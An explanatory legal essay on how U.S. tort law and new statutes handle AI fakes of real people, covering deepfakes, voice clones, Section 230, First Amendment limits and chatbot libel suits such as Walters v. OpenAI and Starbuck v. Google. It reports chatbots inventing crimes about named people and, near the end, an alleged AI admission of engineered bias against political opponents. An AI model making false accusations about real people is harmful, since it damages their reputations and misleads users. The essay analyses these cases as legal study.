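# AI Fakes of Real People: When Existing Tort Law Suffices and When New Statutes Overreach

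## The harms, the two kinds of law and the tests used here

Generative AI can produce a picture, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something that never happened. Chatbots can also invent facts about a named person, often without anyone intending it. American law deals with the results in two ways. The older is tort law, a body of mostly judge-made rules under which an injured person sues for money or a court order. More recently, legislatures have passed many statutes aimed at AI fakes. Peng and Lee (2025) report in *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms* that 47 states had at least one such law by the middle of that year.

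How much of that legislation was necessary is debatable. Peng and Lee regard the old torts as fragmented and badly matched to the speed, scale and anonymity of online fakes. Kadri and West, who surveyed proposed and enacted laws in all fifty states in *Deepfake Torts*, view tort law somewhat more favorably, as a valuable foundation that is nonetheless weak against anonymous makers, viral copying and harm to society at large. Others worry that a law aimed at fakes will also cover satire, criticism and news reports that show a fake.

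A synthetic likeness is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording of an identifiable real person. A deepfake is a synthetic likeness realistic enough that people could take it for an authentic recording, and a voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Such fakes often have two victims: the person deceived and the person whose face, voice or name the fake uses. Someone tricked by a cloned voice into sending money can sue for fraud. The harder legal questions concern the person imitated.

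### Five test cases

Five invented cases cover most of the ground.

- **A, the contractor.** A chatbot tells customers that a former client sued a named contractor for fraud. No such lawsuit exists.
- **B, the actor.** An advertiser runs a commercial with a clone of a working actor's voice. She never agreed to it, and few listeners would know her name.
- **C, the student.** Someone makes a fake nude of an adult student and sends it round a group chat. The image carries the label "AI".
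- **D, the candidate.** A parody video puts invented words in the mouth of a candidate for office.
- **E, the principal.** A realistic fake recording has a school principal making racist remarks.

The principal and the contractor suffer because people believe something false about them, which is the injury that defamation law exists to repair. The fake of the student is labeled as fabricated, so nobody in the group chat has to believe it, but the humiliation is much the same. Peng and Lee cite the scholar Benjamin Sobel, who locates the core harm of deepfakes in the manipulated portrayal of a person, whether or not it conveys a falsehood. That description fits the student's case well but does not fit the contractor's at all, because his involves only a sentence and no likeness, so most deepfake statutes would not cover him.

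The actor loses a fee and control over her voice or likeness, though her reputation may not suffer. The video of the candidate is political speech, and a viewer who gets the joke has not been fooled. It is on the list because a law written for the principal's case can easily cover it too.

### Torts, elements and statutes

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. Every tort has elements, the facts that the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove, and the claim fails if any element is missing, however bad the injury. In a negligence claim, for example, a pedestrian hit by a driver who was looking at his phone must show that he owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that she suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury.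 A defamation plaintiff must instead prove that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement, communicated it without a legal privilege to at least one person other than its subject (publication), was at least negligent in doing so, and thereby harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

Torts also differ in the state of mind they require. Negligence requires only carelessness, while intentional infliction of emotional distress covers extreme and outrageous conduct meant to cause severe anguish. The person who faked the principal's voice plainly meant to do it, but when a chatbot makes up a lawsuit, it is much less obvious whose state of mind counts.

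A plaintiff who wins can recover compensation, including for pain that is hard to value in money, and punitive damages if the conduct was bad enough. Because tort law is mostly state law, the same fake can be actionable in one state and lawful in another.

A legislature can enact a statute to create a crime, give an agency something to enforce, or give victims a new right to sue. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, on intimate images, does the first two. Statutes that give victims a right to sue can be hard to distinguish from tort law. Kadri and West found that legislators frequently borrow the framework of a tort and change parts of it, such as who may sue, what mental state the defendant must have had, and what the victim can recover. It is therefore often useful to compare what a victim must prove in a judge-made claim with which of those requirements the similar statute drops.

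### Four possible defendants

Suppose a colleague with a grudge used a voice-cloning service to make the fake recording of the principal, a parent forwarded it, and a social network carried it to the rest of the town. The principal could conceivably sue the colleague who made the fake, the parent who shared it, the network that hosted it or the AI company that provided the voice-cloning service. The maker is the most blameworthy and usually the hardest to identify. The parent is easy to find but may honestly have thought the recording was genuine. The network and the AI company are the most able to pay damages.

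A victim who sues the network must contend with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* bars courts from treating a "provider or user" of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Because the law covers users, it can protect a parent who merely forwards a recording, as well as the network. A company remains answerable for information it develops itself, since that information does not come from "another" provider. The network in the principal's case looks protected. In the contractor's case the chatbot composed the false sentence, and whether that sentence came from "another" provider is a contested question in the law of chatbot defamation. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law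 or intellectual property law.

### The free-speech limits

The First Amendment limits government power, and a court uses that power when it orders a speaker to pay damages. Free-speech limits therefore apply to tort suits as well as statutes, though in different ways.

How strictly a court reviews a law depends on what the law restricts. A content-based law applies to speech because of what the speech communicates. A ban on fake videos of candidates is content-based, since an official has to watch the video to know whether the ban applies. Such laws are presumptively unconstitutional and must pass strict scrutiny, which requires them to be "the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling state interest", as the Supreme Court put it in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). A content-neutral law, such as a limit on night-time noise, gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires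 it to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Laws that restrict only unprotected speech need no more than a rational basis.

The choice of test can decide the case. *Paxton* concerned a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, reasoning that it burdened adults only incidentally while keeping minors from material they had no right to see. Lawyers litigating a deepfake statute will also spend much of their effort arguing over which test applies.

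Speech falls outside ordinary protection only if it belongs to one of a few historic categories. *Paxton* lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Falsehood is not on the list, and *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) settled the point. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to claim military decorations falsely. Alvarez lied about having received the Medal of Honor, pleaded guilty, and challenged the Act, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional. According to Justia's summary of the case, falsity alone does not take speech outside the First Amendment, and the government needed a direct causal link between the restriction and the harm it wanted to prevent.

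The justices did not agree on the test. Justice Kennedy's opinion, which applied the strictest scrutiny, represented four of the nine, according to the U.S. Courts' *Holding*. Justices Breyer and Kagan agreed that the Act was invalid but used a more lenient standard. A year later, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*, Congress passed a replacement limited to fraudulent claims made with intent to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. The replacement is a good example for drafters because it targets lies told for gain.

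After *Alvarez*, the principal can still sue for the damage a deepfake does to her reputation, just as she could before 2012, because Kennedy's opinion named defamation as one of the historic exceptions to First Amendment protection. Peng and Lee overstate the ruling's reach when they list it among the obstacles to such a suit. The ruling is a problem for a legislature that wants to punish a fake simply for being fake.

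The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) reinforces the point. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and a counsellor who uses only talk therapy challenged the law. The state defended it by pointing to older laws on licensing, informed consent and malpractice. The justices refused to combine these separate traditions into a new, broader category of less protected speech, and cited *Alvarez* as an earlier example of such a refusal. A state that relied on defamation, fraud and obscenity law to claim a general power over "synthetic media" would be making a very similar argument.

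*Chiles* also helps to explain why a tort may survive where a statute on the same subject fails. A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove an injury and show that the doctor's breach caused it. The Supreme Court observed that such requirements can leave "breathing room for protected speech". Colorado's law had none, and it allowed fines and loss of a licence for the words themselves. A deepfake statute that omits falsity, fault or injury makes claims easier for victims to prove, but it also removes the requirements that kept the older claim within constitutional bounds.

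Some content-based deepfake laws may still survive a court challenge. Colorado's law favoured one viewpoint over another, which is the most suspect kind of speech regulation. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would pose a harder question, because the Court has often been less strict where it sees no realistic risk of official censorship. A ban on fake nudes of people who never consented favours no opinion, so courts might treat it less strictly. They are less likely to do so for bans on deceptive videos of politicians, because the officials who write and enforce those bans are often the people in the videos.

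### When a tort suffices and when a statute overreaches

Whether a tort suffices for a given harm depends on five questions. Do its elements fit the facts? Can the victim find the defendant? Is someone who can pay liable? Does relief come in time? Do most states recognize the claim?

Defamation closely fits the principal's facts, but the second question is harder. If the maker used a throwaway account, she may have nobody to sue. If he has no money, her judgment is worth little, and a verdict two years later will not undo a suspension in the first week. The actor can identify the advertiser, and it has money, but she may have no claim in some states. Peng and Lee report that states do not uniformly protect voice, and that some do not recognise a right of publicity (a person's right to control certain uses of their name, likeness or voice) at all. The "most states" threshold is rough, since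 a claim available in thirty-five states does not help a victim in the other fifteen.

Existing tort law should not be expected to work perfectly. Victims of hit-and-run drivers also face defendants who have vanished or have no money, and few people conclude from this that negligence law needs a new element. A proposed statute should be judged by what it would change. Giving the principal another right to sue the same untraceable person would not help her. A duty on hosts to remove a recording could bring faster relief, and a criminal offence brings investigators who can trace an account at public expense. A statute deserves credit for these gains, assessed one question at a time.

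A statute overreaches when it restricts protected speech without a comparable improvement in victims' remedies. Almost any law about speech restricts some protected speech, so overreach depends mostly on how much the statute improves remedies. A duty to take down the student's image may be worth having even if it also removes a few lawful posts, though people will differ about how many is too many. A special right for the candidate to sue over parody adds very little, because he can already sue if a video defames him. Overreach in this sense differs from unconstitutionality, because a court may uphold a law that does more harm than good, or strike down a sensible one for a drafting fault that the legislature could fix.

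Four terms describe ways a law can harm lawful speech, and people often use them interchangeably. Vagueness is wording that does not tell people what the law forbids, or that leaves enforcers to decide. Overbreadth means that a law, however clear, punishes a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may lawfully punish. A chilling effect occurs when people withhold or remove lawful speech for fear of liability. Selective enforcement means enforcing a law against some violators and not others because of who they are or what they say.

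Courts can strike a law down for vagueness or overbreadth. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations*, a broadcast-indecency case described in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the regulator had moved abruptly from punishing repeated expletives to punishing fleeting ones, and Justice Kennedy faulted it for failing to give broadcasters fair notice. Overbreadth is unusual because a defendant whom the law could validly punish may still challenge it on the ground that it would deter protected speech, as SCOTUSblog explained in its analysis of *United States v. Hansen* (2023).

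A single statute can have all four faults. Suppose a state makes it a crime to share "misleading synthetic content" about a candidate. It is unclear whether an obvious joke is "misleading", and if it is, the law covers the parody video in case D. A comedian who reads the statute drops the sketch, and a platform deletes the copies already online. A local prosecutor running for re-election charges only people who mocked his own party.

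## Defamation when someone publishes a fabricated quote, recording or video

Courts applied defamation law to invented quotations long before voice cloning existed. A plaintiff must prove, among other things, defamatory meaning and fault. A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower the community's opinion of a person or expose her to hatred, contempt or ridicule. A false report that someone was born in Ohio does not meet this test, and a true report that she has a criminal record is not defamation because the statement must also be false.

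How much fault a defamation plaintiff must prove depends on who she is. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official sued over factual errors in a civil-rights advertisement, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that public officials must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later decisions extended the rule to public figures such as celebrities.

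The term "actual malice" is misleading because it does not mean spite. A speaker is reckless only if he "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement or was well aware that it was probably false, so carelessness alone is not enough. The public figure must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual one in civil cases.

Ten years after *Sullivan*, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, the Supreme Court declined to impose the same burden on private people. States may set their own standard for private plaintiffs, provided it requires some fault. As George (2024) explains in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, most states chose negligence, so a plaintiff must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care to check. *Gertz* still required knowledge or recklessness for punitive damages.

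### The invented quotation

The leading case on fabricated quotes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Janet Malcolm had written an unflattering New Yorker profile of Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst whom the Sigmund Freud Archives had dismissed. She quoted him as saying that two senior colleagues had treated him like "an intellectual gigolo". The phrase did not appear in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. On the tape he said they had considered him "a private asset but a public liability". Malcolm replied that some conversations had gone unrecorded and that she had typed up notes of them. Masson sued, and six passages reached the Supreme Court.

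Justice Kennedy's opinion describes two ways in which a fabricated quotation can injure someone. It can attribute a false fact to the speaker, as when a writer invents an official's admission that he was once convicted of a serious crime. It can also injure the speaker simply because people believe he said it. Kennedy's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. Had a reporter made it up, Lennon might have had a claim whether or not the comparison was accurate. The principal's injury is of the second kind, because attributing the racist remarks to her harms her whether or not the remarks are true.

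Kennedy also observed that people readily believe a quotation in which the speaker condemns himself, because few of us do that without reason. A voice clone makes the effect stronger because listeners think they have heard the speaker for themselves, while readers of a printed quotation know that it reached them through a journalist.

The justices still rejected Masson's argument that any knowing change beyond corrections of grammar and syntax should make a quotation false. Kennedy wrote that reporters routinely reconstruct speech from notes, so an alteration counts only if it materially changes the meaning. The Court also rejected the appeals court's rule, which protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. It allowed five of Masson's six passages to go to a jury. The sixth concerned his middle name. Malcolm quoted him as saying that he adopted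 it because "it sounded better", while on tape he said he "just liked it".

The test of whether an edit materially changes the speaker's meaning carries over to synthetic media fairly well. An editor who uses AI to remove a speaker's stammer, or to dub her speech into Spanish in her own voice, does not defame her as long as the meaning survives. An editor who cuts the word "not" out of a genuine recording may defame her, even though every remaining sound is authentic. A statute that covers only AI-generated material can wrongly penalize the first editor and miss the second. Kennedy saw no need for a special rule on quotations, because libel law already applies the same test of falsity to every kind of communication.

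Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury at the second of two trials after the ruling found some of the quotations false and one of them defamatory, but did not find that Malcolm had written them with the required recklessness.

### The person who makes a fake and the person who shares it

George argues that the makers of deepfakes always know that the content is fake, because they used a synthetic process to make it. Public figures should therefore be able to prove actual malice, normally the hardest part of their case, against the maker of a convincing fake. A maker who says he meant no harm, or was only entertaining people, has no defence on this point, because actual malice depends on what he knew about the truth of the statement.

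Under the common-law republication rule, a person who shares a defamatory fake can be liable as if he had published it first, although someone who merely transmits it is liable only if he knows or has reason to know that it is defamatory. A public figure would have to prove that the sharer knew the clip was fake or seriously doubted that it was real, and most people who pass on a scandalous recording believe it. A private plaintiff has to prove only negligence, and George expects that standard to make many people liable for distributing fakes they did not create.

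That seems optimistic for anything shared online. Section 230 may shield many people who share a fake, and George acknowledges in a footnote that the republication rule has lost most of its force on the internet. People who add a claim of their own, such as "I was in the room when she said this", are the most exposed because Section 230 does not protect statements they write themselves.

### The principal's case

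The principal's claim against the colleague who made the recording is about as strong as a defamation claim can be. Nothing in the recording suggests that it is fiction, so a reasonable listener would believe she made the remarks. She must persuade a jury that she never made them, which may require a forensic expert and testimony from anyone supposedly in the room. Being thought to have made racist remarks plainly damages a principal's reputation in her community and harms her in her job, and the voice identifies her. Sending the file to even one teacher is publication. The colleague knew that the recording was false, and the principal's suspension is evidence of harm.

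Courts have disagreed about whether a public-school principal like her is a public official. The answer hardly matters in her case against the colleague, who acted with actual malice. It could decide her case against the parent who forwarded the clip believing it was real, because the parent may have been careless but was probably not reckless.

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school system suspended him and later moved him to a middle school. According to a lawsuit he later filed, reported by The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, experts hired by his union concluded within 48 hours that the audio was not genuine. The police took more than three months to say the same. In April 2024 they arrested Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. According to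 WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*, police said that Darien made the clip in retaliation after Eiswert began looking into his handling of school funds and ended his contract.

Prosecutors charged Darien with theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disturbing school operations. None of these charges specifically covers faking a person's voice, and his public defender called the case "a sad attempt to criminalize conduct that is not criminal". In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to a single misdemeanour, disrupting school operations, as Newsday reported. In an Alford plea, a defendant acknowledges the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt. Prosecutors dropped the other charges and asked for six months, according to KVIA, and the judge gave him four. In November 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 20 years in a separate case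 for sexually exploiting boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

Eiswert's civil suit, filed in January 2025, included defamation claims against Darien and two teachers and a negligence claim against the school system. He alleged that Darien emailed the recording to the teachers and that they passed it to students without trying to verify it. The case would have tested how much care ordinary people must take before sharing a recording, and perhaps whether Section 230 protects them. According to The Banner, the parties settled in autumn 2025 on terms that do not appear in the court records, so no jury decided either question.

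A second suit is harder to assess. The speaker in the clip addresses someone called "Kathy", and listeners concluded that this was Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal. She says people called her racist and demanded her resignation. The Banner reported that in June 2026 she sued Darien, the school system and several others for defamation, invasion of privacy and negligent hiring. The recording contains no words attributed to her, so she would have to show that listeners reasonably took it to mean something discreditable about her, for instance that the principal could safely say such things to her. Timing is also a problem, because Maryland generally allows one year for a defamation suit, and Eiswert filed his within days of that limit.

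### Parody

The candidate in case D has a much weaker claim than the principal, although the video of him is also fabricated. A plaintiff must show that a reasonable viewer would take the fake as a statement of fact. Kennedy noted in *Masson* that readers do not always take quotation marks literally. A television critic once printed an imaginary conversation between two people in the industry, and a California court found that no reasonable reader would think the plaintiff had really spoken the lines. An acknowledgment that a work is historical fiction or docudrama may have the same effect.

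Courts have protected some very offensive material because readers could not have taken it as fact, including the liquor-advertisement parody in *Hustler v. Falwell*. George also describes *Pring v. Penthouse*, in which a jury awarded a former Miss Wyoming $26 million over a magazine story about a beauty queen whose sexual powers made a football player levitate. The appeals court threw out the award because no reader could have believed the story.

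George infers that protected parodies usually depict something unrealistic, and often physically impossible, whereas the whole appeal of a deepfake is its realism. The inference is sound for deepfake pornography but risky as a general test. One of the protected pieces she cites, a Texas newspaper's satire featuring a six-year-old in ankle shackles, is absurd but physically possible. Political satire often has a politician say, in an ordinary setting, what the satirist thinks he really believes. A lifelike video can do this too, and the joke then depends on other signals, such as the title, the account that posted it, or lines no candidate would say aloud.

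The maker's knowledge that the words are invented also proves less here than in the principal's case. Every parodist knows this, so if that knowledge alone amounted to actual malice, the rule would not protect any satirist whose audience included one gullible voter. The sensible test is whether the parodist knew, or consciously ignored a serious risk, that reasonable viewers would think the video was real. A rival campaign that cuts off the opening title and posts the rest as leaked footage has published a different statement, and the candidate can sue the campaign without suing the comedian.

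### Fakes labelled as fake

An obvious objection to the student's defamation claim in case C is that the image is labeled "AI", so nobody in the group chat has come to believe anything false about her. George quotes two writers who regard this as close to fatal for defamation claims over sexual deepfakes. Jessica Ice argues that "any indication" that a video is fake gives its creator an easy defense, and Aasha Shaik argues that distributors could escape liability by putting the word "fake" in the title.

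George answers that the label describes how the image was made but does not change its message. She argues that a realistic sexual deepfake conveys to viewers that this is how the woman's body looks and how she behaves during sex, and that they go on associating her with the image even when they know a computer produced it. Defamation can arise from implication, so a statement need not be literally believed in every respect. She distinguishes such deepfakes from parody because nothing in them is impossible or exaggerated. She also notes that strangers messaged the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub to ask her rates for sex after a deepfake of her circulated, and that another victim's employer fired her although the content was fake.

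Much of the relevant law comes from two cases about doctored or misleading photographs. In *Burton v. Crowell* (1936), a steeplechase rider had posed for a cigarette advertisement, and the photograph made a saddle strap look like his exposed penis. Judge Learned Hand accepted that nobody could believe what the picture seemed to show, but he let the rider sue because it exposed him to more than trivial ridicule. In *Tharpe v. Lawidjaja* (2014), a federal court in Virginia found crudely edited sexual photographs of a man defamatory. The court held that the photographs, which labeled him a "porn star" and mentioned his employer, implied he was unfit to coach youth soccer.

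*Burton* is the closer precedent, but it is less secure. Hand decided it 28 years before *Sullivan*, when the Constitution placed few limits on libel suits. George accepts that a plaintiff today must prove a false statement of fact, which she defines as a claim that reasonable viewers perceive to be true. This is hard to reconcile with her view that it does not matter whether viewers know the image is synthetic. If they all know, the image conveys only that this woman is a sexual object. That message is degrading, but a jury could not find it factually false in the way it could find that the principal never spoke. *Tharpe* is more recent and more helpful, but the pictures there came with words about a particular man's work.

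The student has a stronger argument against the claim that any label is a complete defence. A court should consider the whole publication as a reasonable viewer would see it. That viewer may not notice a faint watermark in the corner, and "AI-enhanced" suggests that the image began as a real photograph. The student would probably lose against a classmate who sent a clearly labelled image to people who all understood it was fake, but she would have a good claim against anyone who cropped off the label and shared the picture as genuine.

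Shaik also objects that a defamation suit misses the point, because the wrong is the violation of consent and the suit treats looking sexual as a disgrace. George replies that American courts ask only whether a substantial and respectable minority would think less of the plaintiff, and need not agree with that minority. Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, which deals mainly with English law, accepts that such images can be defamatory but expects a privacy claim to work better. He argues that a person's intimate image is private whether or not a particular picture of it is accurate. A privacy claimant therefore does not have to argue in court about whether the picture is true, which is the discussion she wanted to avoid.

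### Flattering and harmless fakes

Even a convincing fake is not defamatory unless it would harm its subject's reputation. Suppose the colleague had instead faked a recording of the principal pledging a month's salary to a children's hospital. The recording would be false, he would know it, and the whole town might hear it, but nobody would think less of her. Her defamation claim would fail even if the recording embarrassed her or cost her the salary.

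A maker who meant to flatter can still be liable if others reasonably understand the fake in a damaging way. A cloned recording of a union leader praising the company's management might sound gracious to most people, but it could be defamatory if the members who elected him heard it as a betrayal. The actor in case B could have a claim if the advertiser used her voice to sell a quack cancer cure, since listeners who recognised it might conclude that she would say anything for money. She would probably have no claim if the advertiser used it to sell ordinary car insurance. Where a fake offends its subject without damaging her reputation, the nearest claim is false light, which not every state recognises.

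## Defamation when a chatbot invents the statement

The colleague who faked the principal's voice knew the principal had never spoken the words, whereas the operators of a language model usually learn that it has generated a false accusation only when the victim complains. The elements of defamation are the same in both cases, but some are harder to apply to a chatbot. Courts must ask whether a reader would take the words as fact, whether anyone besides the victim read them, who published them, and whose state of mind counts.

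Few American courts have dealt with these questions. The law professor Eugene Volokh counted nine such suits by June 2026 in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Most allege that a model invented an accusation, an error known as a hallucination. The plaintiff in *Battle v. Microsoft* alleged that the software had merged documents about two people with similar names. The two newest suits, which Sergii Grybniak brought against Google and X, allege only that AI summaries overstated accusations in published documents. Volokh points out that newspapers often face such claims.

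### Would a reader take the answer as fact?

The fullest ruling so far is *Walters v. OpenAI*, from Georgia. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation. The answer included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and the court papers did not mention him, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. He sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, meaning that she ruled in its favour without a trial, based on the evidence the two sides had already exchanged.

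*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the judge's three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor: no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output as fact, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no damage.

The first reason depends heavily on who Riehl was. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that quotes the order at length, reports that he sat on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction. He was also asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's cutoff date. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false. He had also seen warnings. OpenAI told the court that a line under the text box warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

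If the warnings alone would have been enough in *Walters*, Goldman writes, this kind of lawsuit is moot, because every AI company prints them. Clay Calvert, a media-law scholar writing for the American Enterprise Institute (2025), thinks the result is good policy because it gives companies a reason to warn users repeatedly and to work on reducing errors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) considers the decision reassuring for developers but narrow.

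Volokh argues that disclaimers do not defeat liability, because a statement can defame someone even when readers know there is a considerable risk of error. In a post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, he quotes a warning from OpenAI's technical documentation that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. His argument is the stronger one. The "AI" label on the student's image identifies that particular picture as a fabrication, whereas a notice that a chatbot "may make mistakes" applies to every answer and does not help readers identify the false ones. Someone who says "I could be wrong, but I heard that dentist is under investigation" still damages the dentist's reputation.

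Google has made the disclaimer argument in two pending cases, so far without success. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, sued over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. He alleges that in May 2025 they described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Google replied that its overviews were starting points for research and carried a notice that AI "may include mistakes". In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in northern Illinois, let part of the suit proceed because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

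A respectable version of Google's "starting point" defence is that a tentative answer is valuable to a user who then checks it. In *The First Stab Theory*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh calls this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. Riehl did check the answer he got. A homeowner choosing between three contractors is much less likely to, because after reading that one of them faces a fraud suit, the homeowner can ring the other two.

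### Who read it?

A person libelled in a newspaper can usually produce the article as evidence. A chatbot answers each user privately, so the victim may know only the answers it gave when he asked about himself. Those answers do not count as publication, because only he received them.

Robby Starbuck, an activist known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes, ran into this problem when he sued Google. He accuses the company, in *Complaint, Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), of having "spread radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. The suit rests on 22 statements that Google's AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google has not contended that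 any of the statements is true. It asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case, partly because Starbuck had not alleged who received them.

On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused Google's request. Starbuck had alleged that two people approached him in 2025 after reading such claims. One asked about the assault allegations, and the other apparently believed the story about the riot. He also alleged that his children and colleagues had received false statements, and that Google's AI had admitted giving falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the AI only about the size of its audience. Adams replied that she had to draw inferences in the plaintiff's favour at this stage, and that the figure was possibly right.

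That ruling depends largely on Delaware procedure. Adams described the state's pleading standard as minimal. A claim survives if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", whereas federal courts ask whether it is plausible. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Jane Bambauer describe Delaware's rules as unusually permissive. The ruling therefore decided only that Starbuck may look for evidence. His own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two readers would eventually have to be named and questioned under oath.

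Georgia and Delaware also differ on whether the reader must believe the statement. Cason held that the output conveyed no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it. Adams noted that Delaware plaintiffs need show only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory. The Delaware rule seems sounder on this point, because a reader's disbelief is relevant to how much harm the statement did but is an odd reason to excuse the publisher altogether.

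### Whose words are they?

Section 230 probably doesn't protect AI companies from liability for defamatory statements their chatbots invent. It covers only information from "another" content provider, and it defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Volokh concludes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that a company whose program composes a sentence probably fits that definition. Matt Perault reached the same view in an article that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* introduced, and Columbia Journalism Review describes a consensus among scholars.

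Congress wrote Section 230 to move liability from the host to the author, which presupposes that there is an author. When a search engine displays an extract from a web page, the victim can sue the page's author. But nobody on the internet had accused Walters of embezzlement in that lawsuit, so if OpenAI was not responsible for creating the accusation, no one was. The argument that a model merely recombines what other people have written therefore does not cover this accusation.

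Some outputs are harder to classify. A model may quote a defamatory web page word for word, or a user may type in a false accusation and ask for it in rhyme. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2024) ties the Section 230 analysis to the technical details of how a system works. A retailer that puts another company's model on its website might also argue that the model's maker was the provider. Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* settles these questions, because Cason did not rest her decision on Section 230 and Google did not raise it among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's complaint.

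The Regional Court of Munich I ruled on a similar question on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26), granting an injunction to two publishers whom Google's AI Overviews had linked to an alleged fraud scheme. The underlying warning notice concerned a different company, according to the University of Technology Sydney's site (UTS, 2026). Google invoked the rule that a search engine is directly liable for listing third-party content only if it fails to act on notice of an obvious violation.

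The judges rejected that defence. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, they found that the overview was Google's own content because it combined material from several sources, gave it a structure none of them had, and presented an independent answer. Google said it would appeal, and TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* cautions that the ruling came in preliminary proceedings and concerned specific false statements.

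Security Management reports that the Munich court also held that text from an algorithm has no free-speech protection. American courts may well disagree. Volokh argues in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the *New York Times*, even though the program is not expressing itself. If he is right, the fault rules that protect newspapers also protect AI companies.

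### Whose state of mind counts?

A private plaintiff must usually prove negligence, and *Walters* shows how hard that can be. Cason found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, because OpenAI knew it would make things up. She replied that this would amount to strict liability, since a company whose model still made mistakes would be liable however careful it had been.

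She was right about that argument, but a plaintiff could make a more modest one. He could say that a careful company would have its model check court records, or at least find a source, before generating a claim that a named person had committed a crime. An expert could testify about what such a check costs and whether competitors use one. Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's precautions industry-leading. The difficulty, Goldman points out, is that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while a smaller rival may not.

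A public figure has to show actual malice, which a program cannot have. Volokh stresses in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that Google the company must have had the knowledge or recklessness. Under a rule that Adams applied, the plaintiff must eventually prove that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At a newspaper, these are the reporter and the editor. An AI company has no editor who saw the sentence before the user did. Adams noted that running such a tool is "certainly a team effort" and declined to rule out that the legal department's state of mind could count.

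Starbuck's most unusual evidence is an alleged admission by Google's AI of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google said that manipulative prompts could have produced the admission. Adams conceded that the theory was sensational but let it stand for now. She would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design and report on it accurately.

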